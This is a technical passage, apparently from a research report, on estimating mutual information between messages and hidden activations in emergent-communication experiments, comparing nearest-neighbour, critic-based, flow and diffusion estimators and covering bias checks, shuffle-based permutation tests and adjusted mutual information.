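High dimension is the main reason these estimates fail. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that if every coordinate ranges over a length A and the density has features as small as a, the sample must be much larger than (A/a)^K, where K is the number of coordinates in all. Even if A is only twice a, 64 activations would need far more than 10^19 rounds. With 400 rounds, even a point's nearest neighbour is far away, and the density varies greatly between them. Abdelaleem and colleagues put the practical limit for traditional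 methods at around ten dimensions.

Scaling up one activation leaves the true information unchanged but gives that activation more influence on the distances, so Kraskov and colleagues also suggest rescaling each variable to unit variance. ReLU neurons often output exactly zero, so if a layer has only a few of them, many states may coincide. The distance ε can then be zero, which makes the entropy estimate undefined because it includes log ε. Kraskov and colleagues break such ties by adding noise of about 10^−10.

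That remedy is not suitable for messages with eight symbols. Numbering the symbols 1 to 8 would make symbol 3 a closer neighbour of symbol 4 than of symbol 8, although the numbers are arbitrary. Ross's method needs no distance between symbols. For each round, it finds the k-th nearest state among the rounds with the same symbol, and then counts how many rounds with any symbol have a state at least that close. With N_m for the number of rounds with the symbol and c for the count, the estimate is the average of

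ψ(N) − ψ(N_m) + ψ(k) − ψ(c).

In the 400 rounds, each symbol occurs about 50 times. If the receiver's state is unrelated to the symbol, about one neighbour in eight has the same symbol, so the third such neighbour is about the 24th overall. Then c is about 24, and the contribution is about log₂[(400 × 3)/(50 × 24)] = 0 bits. If the three nearest neighbours all have the same symbol, c is 3 and the contribution is about log₂(400/50) = 3 bits. Ross's estimator has the same trouble with high dimension as KSG. It also needs more than k rounds for every symbol, or for every message if whole messages are used, and a five-symbol message that occurs only once has no neighbour with the same message.

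### Critics

A critic is a network that scores message-state pairs. The researcher trains it to tell real pairs, taken from the same round, from mismatched pairs, which combine a message and a state from different rounds. If messages and states are independent, both kinds of pair have the same distribution and no critic can tell them apart. Otherwise, the researcher can use the scores to estimate the mutual information.

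The link is that mutual information equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution of real pairs, p, from the distribution of mismatched pairs, q. Donsker and Varadhan proved that for any bounded critic T,

I(M;S) ≥ E_p[T] − ln E_q[e^T],

where E_p is the average over real pairs and E_q the average over mismatched ones. The proof constructs a third distribution, r, by multiplying the probability of each mismatched pair by e^T and rescaling so that the total is 1. The right-hand side then equals the mutual information minus the divergence of p from r. That divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is never too large. The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of p/q, plus any constant. A better critic therefore gives a higher bound.

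MINE (mutual information neural estimation) trains a network to maximise the right-hand side, using averages over a batch of examples instead of exact averages. This substitution undermines the guarantee because the logarithm of a small-batch average is, on average, below the logarithm of the true average. MINE subtracts this logarithm, so its estimate for a given critic is too high on average.

Suppose a perfect code has 1,000 equally likely states and a different message for each, so the true information is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A mismatched pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting the code. Suppose also that the critic scores 10 for pairs that fit and 0 for all others. With exact averages, the formula gives 10 − ln(0.999 + 0.001 × e^10), which is just under 6.9. But 88% of batches of 128 mismatched pairs contain no accidental fit. In those batches the subtracted term is zero, so the estimate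 is 10 nats. The average estimate over all batches is about 9.4 nats.

A critic can also memorise the real pairs in its training data. The inequality holds for averages over the whole distribution, so researchers need to evaluate the critic on rounds outside its training data.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, list NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, as another common bound:

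I(M;S) ≥ E_p[T] − E_q[e^(T−1)].

This bound follows from the previous one because ln a is never more than a/e. Both terms are now plain averages, so for a fixed critic and fresh data the estimate is on average no higher than the true mutual information. Estimates from single batches are still unreliable. With the best possible critic for the 1,000-message code, the NWJ estimate is correct on average, but it is 7.9 nats for 88% of batches and about 0.1 for most of the others.

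SMILE reduces this scatter by clipping scores to between −τ and τ in the exponential term of the MINE formula. If τ is 5, no mismatched pair can contribute more than e^5, or about 148. When the critic correctly gives some mismatched pairs scores above τ, clipping makes the subtracted term too small, so SMILE can also overestimate the mutual information.

InfoNCE turns the problem into a line-up. For each state in a batch of K pairs, the critic scores the message that really went with it and the K − 1 messages from the other pairs. The estimate is

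log K + average of log [ e^(T of the real pair) / sum of e^T over all K messages ].

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the right message. It cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed zero and the estimate cannot exceed log K. For a batch of 128, the limit is 7 bits, or 4.85 nats, because picking one message out of 128 takes at most 7 bits, even if the state contains more information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, tested InfoNCE with this batch size on Gaussian data whose true mutual information was 106.3 nats, and the estimate was 4.85 nats.

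The limit does not distort the estimate in the eight-symbol example. A batch of 128 contains about 16 copies of each symbol, and even a perfect critic cannot distinguish identical copies, so the estimate is log₂ 128 − log₂ 16 = 3 bits, the correct value. But five-symbol messages from an alphabet of ten can carry up to 16.6 bits, and an estimate that high would require a batch of at least 100,000.

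Mixed data need little preparation. A critic can take a symbol as a vector with a single 1, or a text as a sequence of tokens, alongside the real-valued state. Foresti and colleagues call these estimators universal because the variables can be of any kind.

### The log-of-sample-size limit

McAllester and Stratos proved that a similar limit applies to every method that gives a lower bound valid for all distributions. Suppose a method takes N pairs and returns a number that, for any distribution, is below the true mutual information with 99% probability. If N is at least 50, this number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats in at least 96% of samples, however large the true value is.

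A simpler version of the theorem shows the idea. Imagine that the researcher knows the distribution p of real pairs exactly and has N samples of mismatched pairs from q. Now consider a different distribution of mismatched pairs:

q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.

Every pair is at least 1/N times as probable under q̃ as under p, so the divergence of p from q̃ is at most ln N. Each draw from q̃ comes from the p part with probability 1/N. With probability at least 1/4, all N draws come from the q part, and the sample then looks exactly like a sample from q. So a method that often returns more than ln N on samples from q also does so on many samples from q̃, where that answer is wrong. If the method may be wrong 1% of the time, it can exceed ln N on at most 4% of samples from q.

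Researchers don't know p in practice, so the full theorem uses a different argument. Information cannot exceed the entropy of the message, so a guaranteed lower bound on information is also a lower bound on entropy. If none of the rare messages in a sample occurs twice, the sample fits a distribution with a few times N² possible messages as well as it fits one with far more. A guaranteed bound has to hold in both cases, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the smaller number, which gives the 2 ln N.

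For 400 rounds the limit is 17 nats, or 24.5 bits, and for a million rounds it is about 47 bits. It is therefore irrelevant to a game with eight symbols. It matters for long texts, where two related messages may share a hundred bits or more. (The theorem also contradicts a proof by the inventors of MINE that a moderate sample is enough for an accurate estimate. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to a misapplied inequality.)

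The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but a large estimate from an estimator with no guarantee may still be accurate. A researcher who can justify an assumption, such as a known number of possible messages, may be able to prove more. An estimate below the limit can also be wrong, since a poor method can produce errors whether the estimate is large or small.

McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that has no guarantee but uses the fact that entropy is easier to bound from above than from below. A model's loss on a message is −log of the probability it gave that message, and its expected loss is at least the entropy of the messages. If the loss is capped, the sampling error of the average loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. They train one model to predict the message without the second variable and another to predict it with that variable, then subtract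 the second model's average loss from the first's. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, because both terms are too high by unknown amounts. The estimate was 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English–German translations. For shuffled pairs, whose true mutual information is zero, it was about −2.5 bits in both cases.

This approach works well for discrete messages. With eight symbols, the observed frequencies give a good estimate of H(M), so only predicting the message from the state requires a model. This model is called a probe, and the resulting estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information if H(M) is known.

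### Flows and diffusion models

Other generative estimators model the states themselves. A normalising flow is an invertible network trained to turn data into Gaussian noise. The estimated density of a state is the Gaussian density of the transformed state, multiplied by a factor for how much the network stretches space at that point. A researcher can then put estimated densities for the state, the message and the pair into the formula for mutual information. Densities fitted separately are usually inconsistent, because the model of the pairs implies a different distribution of states from the model of the states alone. Foresti and colleagues cite evidence that this inconsistency causes a large bias.

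Another design transforms each variable with its own flow. Since each flow is invertible, the mutual information stays the same. If the transformed variables are jointly Gaussian, the information follows from their canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, which are the correlations between matched directions in the two spaces:

I = −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵢ²).

The Gaussian formula can fail when each variable is Gaussian but the two are not jointly Gaussian. Suppose one variable is Gaussian and the other is the same variable multiplied by a random sign. Their correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero information, even though the size of one exactly determines the size of the other. More flexible models of the joint distribution reduce this error but are harder to fit. Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that an invertible network keeps all the dimensions of the data, so a flow on 64 activations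 must still model 64 dimensions.

A discrete symbol has no density, and no invertible map turns eight symbols into a Gaussian variable. One solution is to model the states separately for each symbol, as p(s|m), and average these models, weighted by symbol frequency, to get the overall density p(s). This makes the two densities consistent by construction, and the information is the average of log [p(s|m)/p(s)]. Each of the eight models would have only about 50 rounds to learn from, unless they share most of their parameters.

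Diffusion models avoid calculating densities. They add noise to data in small steps until nothing else remains, and train a network to estimate the score at each step, which is the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. MINDE, a diffusion-based estimator, compares the scores s_A for real pairs with the scores s_B for mismatched pairs:

I ≈ ½ ∫ g(t)² E‖s_A − s_B‖² dt.

Here t is the time in the noising process, g(t) is the strength of the noise, and E is the average over noisy real pairs. For a discrete message, a researcher can add noise only to the state and compare the scores with and without the message as an extra input. If the message and the state are independent, the two scores are equal at every step and the integral is zero.

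InfoBridge uses random paths with fixed ends instead of noise that erases the data. One set of paths connects the members of real pairs, and another connects the members of mismatched pairs. Networks learn the drift of each set, which is the average direction of travel at each point, and the formula again integrates the squared difference between the two drifts. Foresti and colleagues note that this formula is exact, so any error comes from the learned drifts. Symbols must first be encoded as vectors, which leaves the true information unchanged as long as each symbol has its own vector.

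Neither method has a ceiling like that of InfoNCE, but the theorem of McAllester and Stratos does not apply to them because they don't return a guaranteed lower bound. Their errors can also make the estimate positive when the symbol is irrelevant, because even a slight difference between the two learned scores is squared and adds to the estimate. Such differences can easily arise with only a few hundred rounds of data, and Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that training a full diffusion model takes far more data than training a critic.

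## How accurate are these estimators on limited data, and how can a failure be noticed?

Researchers don't know the true mutual information in real recordings, so they can't check an estimate against it directly. They can test the estimator on artificial data for which they know the true value, and look for warning signs when they apply it to real recordings.

### A benchmark with known answers

Foresti and colleagues built their test data in two ways. First, they drew pairs from a simple distribution whose mutual information has a formula, such as correlated Gaussian vectors. They sometimes used an invertible map to bend each variable into circles, half-moons or an S-shaped sheet, which changes the shape of the data but not the mutual information. Second, they picked a digit at random and then two different handwritten examples of it from the MNIST image collection. If the digit is recognisable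 in each image and the two images share no other information, their mutual information is the entropy of the digit, which is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

The table shows estimates for correlated Gaussian vectors, averaged over ten runs. WKL is another nearest-neighbour method, and the version of MINDE shown compares scores with and without the second variable as an extra input.

| Estimator | 4 coordinates each, 316 pairs | 4 coordinates each, 10,000 pairs | 64 coordinates each, 100,000 pairs |
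|---|---|---|---|
| True value (nats) | 8 | 8 | 128 |
| KSG | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| WKL | 8.6 | 8.4 | 60.7 |
| MINE | 6.7 | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| InfoNCE | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| MINDE | 108.2 | 8.1 | 99.6 |

With 316 pairs, slightly fewer than the 400 rounds of the running example, MINDE's estimate was more than 13 times the true value and KSG's was about half of it. WKL came closest, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 1.3 nats between runs. With 64 coordinates and 100,000 pairs, MINDE recovered more than three quarters of the information, while InfoNCE stopped at 6.24 nats, the maximum it can return with a batch of 512.

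Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour methods did best in low dimensions and needed the least computation. Diffusion models did best when there were many dimensions and a lot of information, provided the sample was large. Critics worked well on real images that another network had already compressed. On photographs compressed to 512 numbers, the critics MINE and InfoNCE were never off by more than 0.05 nats, while KSG, a nearest-neighbour method, was too slow to finish and MINDE, a diffusion model, broke down numerically. On uncompressed digit images, where the true mutual information was 2.3 nats, MINE was off by 0.40 nats.

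A symbol chosen from eight carries at most 2.08 nats, and most of the methods do well in that range. In one test, one variable was a rounded version of the other, and they shared 2 nats of information. With 10,000 pairs, KSG and InfoNCE were off by 0.03 nats and MINE by 0.06. KSG works here because rounded numbers, unlike symbols, have an order. For independent variables, the nearest-neighbour methods and critics were within 0.01 nats of zero on all the continuous distributions without added maps, but MINDE was off by 1.77 nats on one of them.

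These figures depend heavily on the shape of the data. At a true value of 3 nats, InfoNCE's error was 0.06 on plain Gaussian data and 1.72 after the S-shaped map. Converting each of the 64 Gaussian coordinates to a uniform one cut MINDE's estimate from about 100 nats to 50, although this relabelling left the true value unchanged at 128.

### Why large values are hard to measure

Mutual information is hard to estimate partly because the required sample grows exponentially with the true value. Suppose a state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the message names which of n equal intervals contains it. The mutual information is log n, but a researcher needs at least n rounds to see every message once. An estimator can still return a value far above log N from N samples, as MINDE did when it returned 108 nats from 316 pairs. Foresti and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that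 an estimator that assumes nothing about the distribution cannot return more than log N. But a sample of that size cannot justify a value that high without further assumptions.

Limited numerical precision also makes high mutual information hard to estimate. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which rises very steeply as ρ approaches 1. An error of 0.0001 in ρ changes the result by 0.0007 nats if the true value is 1 nat, but by about 0.3 nats if it is 4 nats. A computer that stores numbers to about six decimal places cannot reliably distinguish values above roughly 6.6 nats, however much data it has.

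Rare but informative messages make mutual information hard to estimate, even when its total is small. Suppose a sender emits the same "nothing to report" symbol in 99% of rounds and otherwise uses one of 1,000 equally likely messages, each with its own state. The mutual information is 0.125 nats, and over nine tenths of it comes from the rare rounds. A sample of 400 rounds contains about four of these, give or take two. Even a researcher who knew the exact log-ratio for every message-state pair would get estimates with a standard deviation of 0.057 nats, nearly half the true value.

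### When only a few dimensions matter

Two long vectors may be related through only a few underlying quantities. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested whether critics can take advantage of this. They drew ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables with 4 bits of mutual information in total. A fixed random network turned the first members of the pairs into a vector of 500 numbers, and a second network did the same with the other members. The estimators received only the long vectors.

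From 256 samples, an InfoNCE critic trained under their protocol gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits on such data, and the two versions of MINDE gave 131 and 412 bits even with 16,384 samples. The protocol did very well with 256 samples, but with 16,384 it gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, which is further from the true value despite the smaller error bar. The error bar reflects scatter and does not include a bias that affects every part of the data equally.

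The critic failed when Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over more underlying pairs. With 100 pairs, each had a correlation of only about 0.23, and the critic recovered only part of the information, even from about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, no sample they tried was large enough. Chance correlations among many variables hide weak real ones. In a linear Gaussian model, the number of samples needed to detect anything grows roughly as K²/I, where K is the number of underlying pairs and I is the total information. For 4 bits, their full formula gives one or two samples for 10 pairs, about 550 for 100 and about 18,000 for 500. An accurate estimate takes more than these minimums. 400 rounds would probably be too few to detect a code that spread 4 bits over 100 directions.

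At a true value of 8 bits, the choice of estimator mattered more. InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, its limit for a batch of 128. SMILE greatly overestimated the value as the sample grew, because larger samples allowed longer training. Abdelaleem and colleagues corrected the overestimation with a critic that represents each variable as a noisy vector and is penalised for departing from a standard Gaussian. The noise prevents the critic from memorising fine details of individual samples, and SMILE then stayed close to 8 bits.

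In another test, paired noisy images of the same handwritten digit shared log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. With 16,384 pairs of 784-pixel images, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. About 512 pairs were enough to detect a dependence, but with fewer than about 4,000 the method would have underestimated its size.

For photographs of ten kinds of object, the estimate was still rising at the largest sample sizes. After a pretrained image network compressed the photographs, the estimate quickly settled at about 3 bits. Processing cannot add information, so this plateau gives a lower limit on the information the photographs share, although Abdelaleem and colleagues treat it as an upper limit.

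### Recomputing the estimate on smaller samples

The true mutual information does not depend on the sample size, so an estimate that changes steadily with sample size must be biased. We can therefore detect bias without knowing the true value.

For example, in the 8-by-8 table with unrelated states and symbols, the average plug-in estimate is about 0.09 bits from all 400 rounds, 0.19 bits from halves and 0.42 bits from quarters. If we plot these values against the number of parts, a straight line through the first two reaches almost exactly zero at "zero parts", which corresponds to an infinite sample. The points follow a straight line as long as the first-order formula holds, meaning the bias is proportional to 1/N. The value for quarters lies above the line because the formula no longer holds at that sample size. Strong curvature is therefore a sign that the samples are too small for the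 extrapolation.

The method became established in work on neurons. Strong, Koberle and colleagues, in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, recorded a cell that responds to motion in the visual system of a fly. They divided its activity into 3-millisecond steps, each with or without a spike, and treated a run of steps as a word. They then computed the plug-in entropy of the words from different fractions of the data and fitted

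S = S₀ + S₁/size + S₂/size²,

taking S₀ as the value for infinite data. For words of 30 milliseconds, the correction was less than 0.001. For words of about 100 milliseconds, of which some 200,000 were reasonably likely, the S₂ term became important and the extrapolation was no longer reliable.

Strong and colleagues also had an independent check, a lower bound on the entropy computed from the probability that two random observations are the same word. Sampling errors affect this bound less than the plug-in estimate. At about 100 milliseconds, the plug-in estimate fell below the bound, which is impossible for the true entropy. The curve became unreliable at the same point.

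Subsets can also help in choosing an estimator's settings. Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, applied KSG to 400 samples from two correlated Gaussian variables with mutual information of 0.322 bits, and to subsets of as few as 40. The estimates were clearly too low with k = 20 neighbours, and they scattered widely and were sometimes negative with k = 1. With k = 4, they had little bias and little scatter. Foresti and colleagues found the smallest average KSG error at k = 1, but their tests included mutual information values up to 10 nats, where blurring fine structure adds more error than scatter does.

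### A protocol for critics

Abdelaleem and colleagues combine these checks with rules for training a critic. Their preferred critic turns each variable into a short vector, and its score for a pair is the product of the two vectors, summed over their coordinates. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with InfoNCE. If the estimate comes close to the logarithm of the batch size, increase the batch or switch to SMILE. If InfoNCE and SMILE disagree substantially, use SMILE with the noisy critic.
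2. During training, compute the estimate on both the training data and a held-out batch. The training value keeps rising, while the held-out value rises and then falls as the critic starts to memorise. Find the point where the held-out value peaks, and report the training value at that point.
3. Divide the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten. Train a new critic on each part and average the estimates for each number of parts.
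4. Start with vectors of length 1 and repeat with longer ones until the estimate levels off. In the 500-dimensional test, a length of 32 was enough.
5. Plot the average estimate against the number of parts γ and fit a₂γ² + a₁γ + a₀. If a₂ is more than a tenth of a₁ in size, drop the largest γ and fit again. If this leaves only five parts or fewer, report that estimation has failed.
6. Otherwise, fit a straight line and report its value at γ = 0, with an interval for the uncertainty.

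One could extrapolate from a curve, but if the quadratic term is large, the terms after it probably are too. In the synthetic tests, the held-out batch had 128 pairs even when the training set had fewer. Someone with only 400 rounds would have to set aside about a third of them to hold out that many.

### Is it legitimate to report a training value?

Reporting the value from the training data goes against usual machine learning practice and gives up the guarantee that evaluating a critic on fresh data can provide. Abdelaleem and colleagues defend it by comparing the training and held-out values. A critic trained on other data can score no higher on the held-out data than the critic that fits them best. If the two datasets are the same size and come from the same source, their best possible scores are equal on average. The held-out value is therefore no higher on average than the training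 value of a fully fitted critic, and it is too low if that training value is correct.

That leaves open whether the training value is correct. Similar reasoning suggests it is too high for a fully trained critic. The best possible score on the training data is at least as high as the ideal critic's, and with a bound like NWJ the ideal critic's score equals the true mutual information on average. Stopping early lowers the training value, so the rule works if this reduction roughly cancels the overestimate. Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume the trained critic is close to the ideal one.

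The evidence that the errors cancel is empirical. The protocol never significantly overshot the true value in experiments that included a standard set of 40 test distributions. But every distribution in that set had a real dependence of at least 0.18 nats. Overestimation matters most when there is no dependence, and that case needs a separate test. Reporting the held-out value alongside the training value takes no extra work and shows how much the result depends on which one is used.

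### Failures that the checks miss

An estimate that changes with sample size along a straight line can still lead to the wrong value. In one of the 40 test distributions, a spiral map distorted three-dimensional Gaussian data with a true mutual information of 1.02 nats. A small critic gave 0.69 ± 0.04, and its trend passed the test for straightness. A critic with layers 16 times as wide gave 0.99 ± 0.05. The small critic could not represent the dependence, so more data would not have helped. Because it took both variables together as one input, it had no vector length that could be increased as a check, and the problem was found only by trying a larger network.

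Abdelaleem and colleagues also applied their checks to GAN-DIME, an estimator that trains a critic on one objective and then computes the information from it with a separate formula. On the 500-dimensional data with 4 bits of true mutual information, it gave 1.14 ± 0.15 bits from 256 samples, yet passed the test for straightness. The estimates from the smallest subsets were close to zero and consistently below the fitted line, so the researchers added a check for such patterns. With 16,384 samples, the trend was nearly straight and the result was 3.51 ± 0.06 bits. They describe this as a bias that the protocol detects, but they could recognise it only because they knew the true value.

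### Assuming that neurons are independent

Another approach assumes a structure for the states themselves. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, studied recordings of up to 11,523 neurons, each either active or silent, while a mouse viewed one of 32 images. They assumed that the neurons fire independently once the image is known. They then needed only one firing probability for each neuron and image, instead of a probability for every pattern of activity.

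From these probabilities they simulated 10,000 pairs of image and response. For each pair they took the log of the ratio between the response's probability given the image and its overall probability, then averaged these logs to get the mutual information. The results closely matched the exact values in a model where those were known. For a mouse viewing striped patterns, 613 neurons were enough to bring the mutual information within 1% of its 5-bit maximum.

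The simulation adds little error, but estimating the firing probabilities from limited recordings introduces bias. Li and colleagues show that this bias scales as K(N + 1)/(2T) nats for K stimuli, N neurons and T observations, and they remove it by extrapolating from estimates on fractions of the data. In the running example, a researcher could record each of the 64 activations as high or low. With eight symbols and 400 rounds, the formula gives a bias of 0.65 nats, or 0.94 bits, nearly a third of the 3-bit maximum.

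The assumption of independence can cause a larger error that extrapolation does not remove. In the two-by-two table, the sender's symbol and state share 0.278 bits. Suppose ten activations in the receiver are exact copies of one another and match that symbol four times in five. Together they also carry 0.278 bits about the symbol, but the model counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence and gives 0.93 bits, however many rounds the researcher records. Such duplication is likely in an artificial layer because its neurons share their inputs.

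Li and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing the correlations between neurons in the data with those the model predicts. The two agreed well for striped patterns and less well for natural images. For 53 neurons from a salamander's retina, the model missed strong correlations. A researcher can make the same comparison for the activations in a hidden layer.

### Hidden states of unknown dimension

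Nobody knows in advance how many directions in a hidden layer are related to a message. The critic's vector length at the plateau estimates that number, but only if the sample is large enough to detect the dependence. With smaller samples, Abdelaleem and colleagues got estimates near zero at every vector length. A flat curve near zero could therefore mean either that there is no information or that it is spread across too many directions to detect with that sample.

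When messages use only eight symbols, a critic needs just eight scores for each state, so vectors of length 8 are always enough. Long texts and continuous vectors have no such limit. With a small alphabet, the difficulty is learning how the scores depend on the activations. The closest comparison among these tests is the digit images, which have ten classes and required hundreds of pairs for detection and thousands for an accurate value. Hidden activations may be easier than raw pixels, as the compressed photographs were, but only if the layer keeps the relevant classes well apart.

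Researchers can also adapt the benchmark's method to their own recordings. They could divide the 400 recorded states into eight equal groups along some direction in the activations and use the group number as an artificial message. Replacing half of these messages with random symbols leaves a known mutual information of 0.78 bits. If an estimator returns nearly zero for these data, a near-zero estimate for the real messages is weak evidence that they carry no information. Repeating the test with directions along which the states vary little would show how small a variation the estimator can detect.

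## How does shuffling the data show what chance alone would produce?

Shuffling removes whatever dependence the recorded data contain between messages and states, whereas planting a known dependence in the data shows whether an estimator can find it. To shuffle, the researcher keeps the 400 states in place and randomly reassigns the 400 messages among them. Every symbol and every state class occurs as often as before, but any association that remains between them is due to chance.

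The permutation test compares the real estimate with estimates from many shuffles:

1. Compute the statistic, such as the plug-in mutual information, from the real pairs.
2. Re-pair the messages with the states at random.
3. Recompute the statistic in the same way, repeating every step that used the pairing.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are S shuffled values.
5. Count the shuffled values that match or exceed the real one, call this number b, and report p = (b + 1)/(S + 1).

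Suppose the 8-by-8 table from 400 rounds gives an estimate of 0.13 bits. The estimates from 999 shuffles average about 0.09 bits, and 24 of them are at least 0.13. Then p is (24 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.025. If messages and states were unrelated, a p-value this small would occur in at most one sample in forty.

### Why a biased estimator does no harm

The test relies on exchangeability, meaning that re-pairing the data leaves its joint distribution unchanged if the null hypothesis is true. Independent repetitions of the same game meet this condition, but recordings that drift over time may not.

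Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, give a short proof that the test is then valid. Under the null hypothesis, shuffling the recording before the researcher saw it would not change the probability of any dataset, so the proof can treat the recording as already shuffled. The "real" pairing is then a random shuffle of the original recording, and so is each of the researcher's own shuffles, because shuffling a shuffled recording gives another random order. The real value is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the S + 1 values. It is one of the k largest with probability k/(S + 1), or less if there are ties.

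The proof holds for any sample size and any formula for the statistic. When the variables are independent, an estimator that is 0.09 bits too high is too high for both the real and the shuffled pairs. Berrett and Samworth (2017), in *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information*, apply the same argument to a nearest-neighbour estimate for continuous vectors. Their test's false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level for every sample size and number of neighbours. In Tsuruyama's simulations of 567 tissue cells, a shuffle test at the 5% level gave a false alarm in 4.4% of the samples with no dependence.

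Shuffling leaves the separate entropies of messages and states unchanged (*The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, 2017), so only the joint entropy varies. A bias correction that depends only on the sample size and on how often each message and each state occurs shifts all S + 1 values equally, so it leaves p unchanged.

The proof requires the shuffles to come from a complete set, meaning that one shuffle followed by another is also in the set. Some researchers have used only "balanced" shuffles, in which each new group takes equally from the old ones. Hemerik and Goeman warn that these shuffles don't form a complete set and that the resulting tests give too many false alarms.

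### Why p is never zero

The formula adds 1 to both counts because the real pairing is one of the S + 1 equally likely arrangements. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(S + 1). With 200 shuffles, p is at most 0.05 when b is 9 or less. This covers 10 of the 201 equally likely values of b, so the false positive rate is 10/201, or just under 5%. With 199 or 999 shuffles, it is exactly 5% if there are no ties.

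Many programs report b/S instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this raises the error rate because it treats an estimated probability as exact. With 200 shuffles, b = 10 would also count as significant, and the error rate would be 11/201, or 5.5%. With 25 shuffles it would be 2/26, or 7.7%. The problem is much worse when a researcher runs many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and none has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for the number of tests can remove them.

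With the correct formula, using few shuffles only reduces power, the probability of detecting a real dependence. With 19 shuffles, the real value must exceed all of them to reach a p-value of 0.05. The result also depends more on which shuffles happen to be drawn. If 2.5% of all possible shuffles reach the real value of 0.13 bits, a test using 99 of them will still give a p-value above 0.05 about one time in ten.

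### Subtracting the shuffled mean

Subtracting the mean of the shuffled estimates from the original estimate also corrects for bias, giving 0.13 − 0.09 = 0.04 bits. This number estimates how much information the messages and internal states share, whereas the p-value measures how often chance alone would produce an estimate at least as large as the original.

The subtraction is exact, on average, when messages and states are independent, because the real pairs are then statistically the same as shuffled ones. It remains accurate when the dependence is weak. *Information and Protein Interfaces* tested it on contacts between 79 types of atom in protein complexes. As the sample grew to about 150,000 contacts, the uncorrected estimate fell towards the corrected one, which had already settled by about 8,400 contacts.

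When the dependence is strong, as with the perfect code in an 8-by-8 table, the shuffles have a larger bias than the real data. Suppose a sender chooses between two of the eight symbols in each state, and each symbol is used in two states. The true mutual information is 2 bits, and the Panzeri-Treves formula gives a bias of only 0.002 bits. Subtracting the shuffled mean from the estimate would give about 1.91 bits.

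That error is tolerable, but with sparse data it can be almost as large as the true value. Suppose the 100,000 possible five-symbol messages are divided equally among the eight classes, so that each class has 12,500 synonyms of its own. Each message then identifies its class, and the plug-in estimate from 400 rounds averages 2.99 bits, close to the true 3. But nearly every message occurs only once, so the shuffled data give almost the same average, and subtracting it leaves less than 0.004 bits. Neuroscientists have met the same kind of failure. *Diagrammatic expansion for the mutual-information rate in the realm of limited statistics* (2025) uses shuffled spike times to correct entropy estimates, but for one of the methods it examines, the shuffles overestimated the bias so much that they were useless.

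*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) recommends an analytic correction to avoid false positives when testing independence, but such a correction does not remove the scatter in the estimates. In the 8-by-8 example with no dependence, nearly half of the corrected estimates would still be above zero, so a corrected estimate must still be compared with a null distribution.

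The other half would be below zero, and replacing these with zero is a mistake. Berman, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?*, subtracted shuffled means to measure how strongly characters in a text depend on characters further back. They kept the negative values, because discarding them while keeping the positive errors would have made the dependence seem to reach further than it does. For unrelated 8-by-8 data, setting negative values to zero would raise the average from zero to about 0.007 bits.

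### Adjusted mutual information

Researchers also use the shuffled mean to put different codes on one scale. Adjusted mutual information comes from work on comparing two ways of sorting the same objects into clusters. It is needed because, as *FastAMI* (2023) notes, the unadjusted value tends to rise with the number of clusters. The adjusted value is

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max[H(M), H(S)] − E[I]),

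where E[I] is the average over all shuffles. It is 1 for a perfect one-to-one match and averages 0 under independence. In the running example, it is 0.04/(3 − 0.09), or about 0.014.

*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) notes that E[I] can be found without going through all N! shuffles. If a state class occurs a times and a symbol occurs c times, the number of times n that a shuffle pairs them follows the hypergeometric distribution, as does the number of aces in c cards drawn from a deck of N cards, a of which are aces. Each pair of state class and symbol contributes the average of (n/N) log[Nn/(ac)] over this distribution, and E[I] is the sum of these contributions.

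In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) used adjusted mutual information to compare codes from different games. In one game, a teacher described a single picture, such as a red triangle, to a student who saw the same pictures. In another, the two saw different examples of the same concept. Students in the single-picture game were right 97% of the time on familiar concepts, but the adjusted mutual information between messages and concepts was only 0.04. In the concept game, accuracy was 88% and the adjusted value was 0.66. Mu and Goodman conclude from this and other measures that the concept game leads to more systematic language.

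A low adjusted score, such as the 0.04 for the single-picture messages, can mean that the wording is inconsistent, that the sample is small, or that the messages lack information about the concept. Teachers could form more than half a million messages using up to five words from a set of 14, and their wording for a given concept varied enormously. When most messages in a sample are unique, E[I] is close to the maximum, so the adjusted value is close to zero even for a perfect code with many synonyms.

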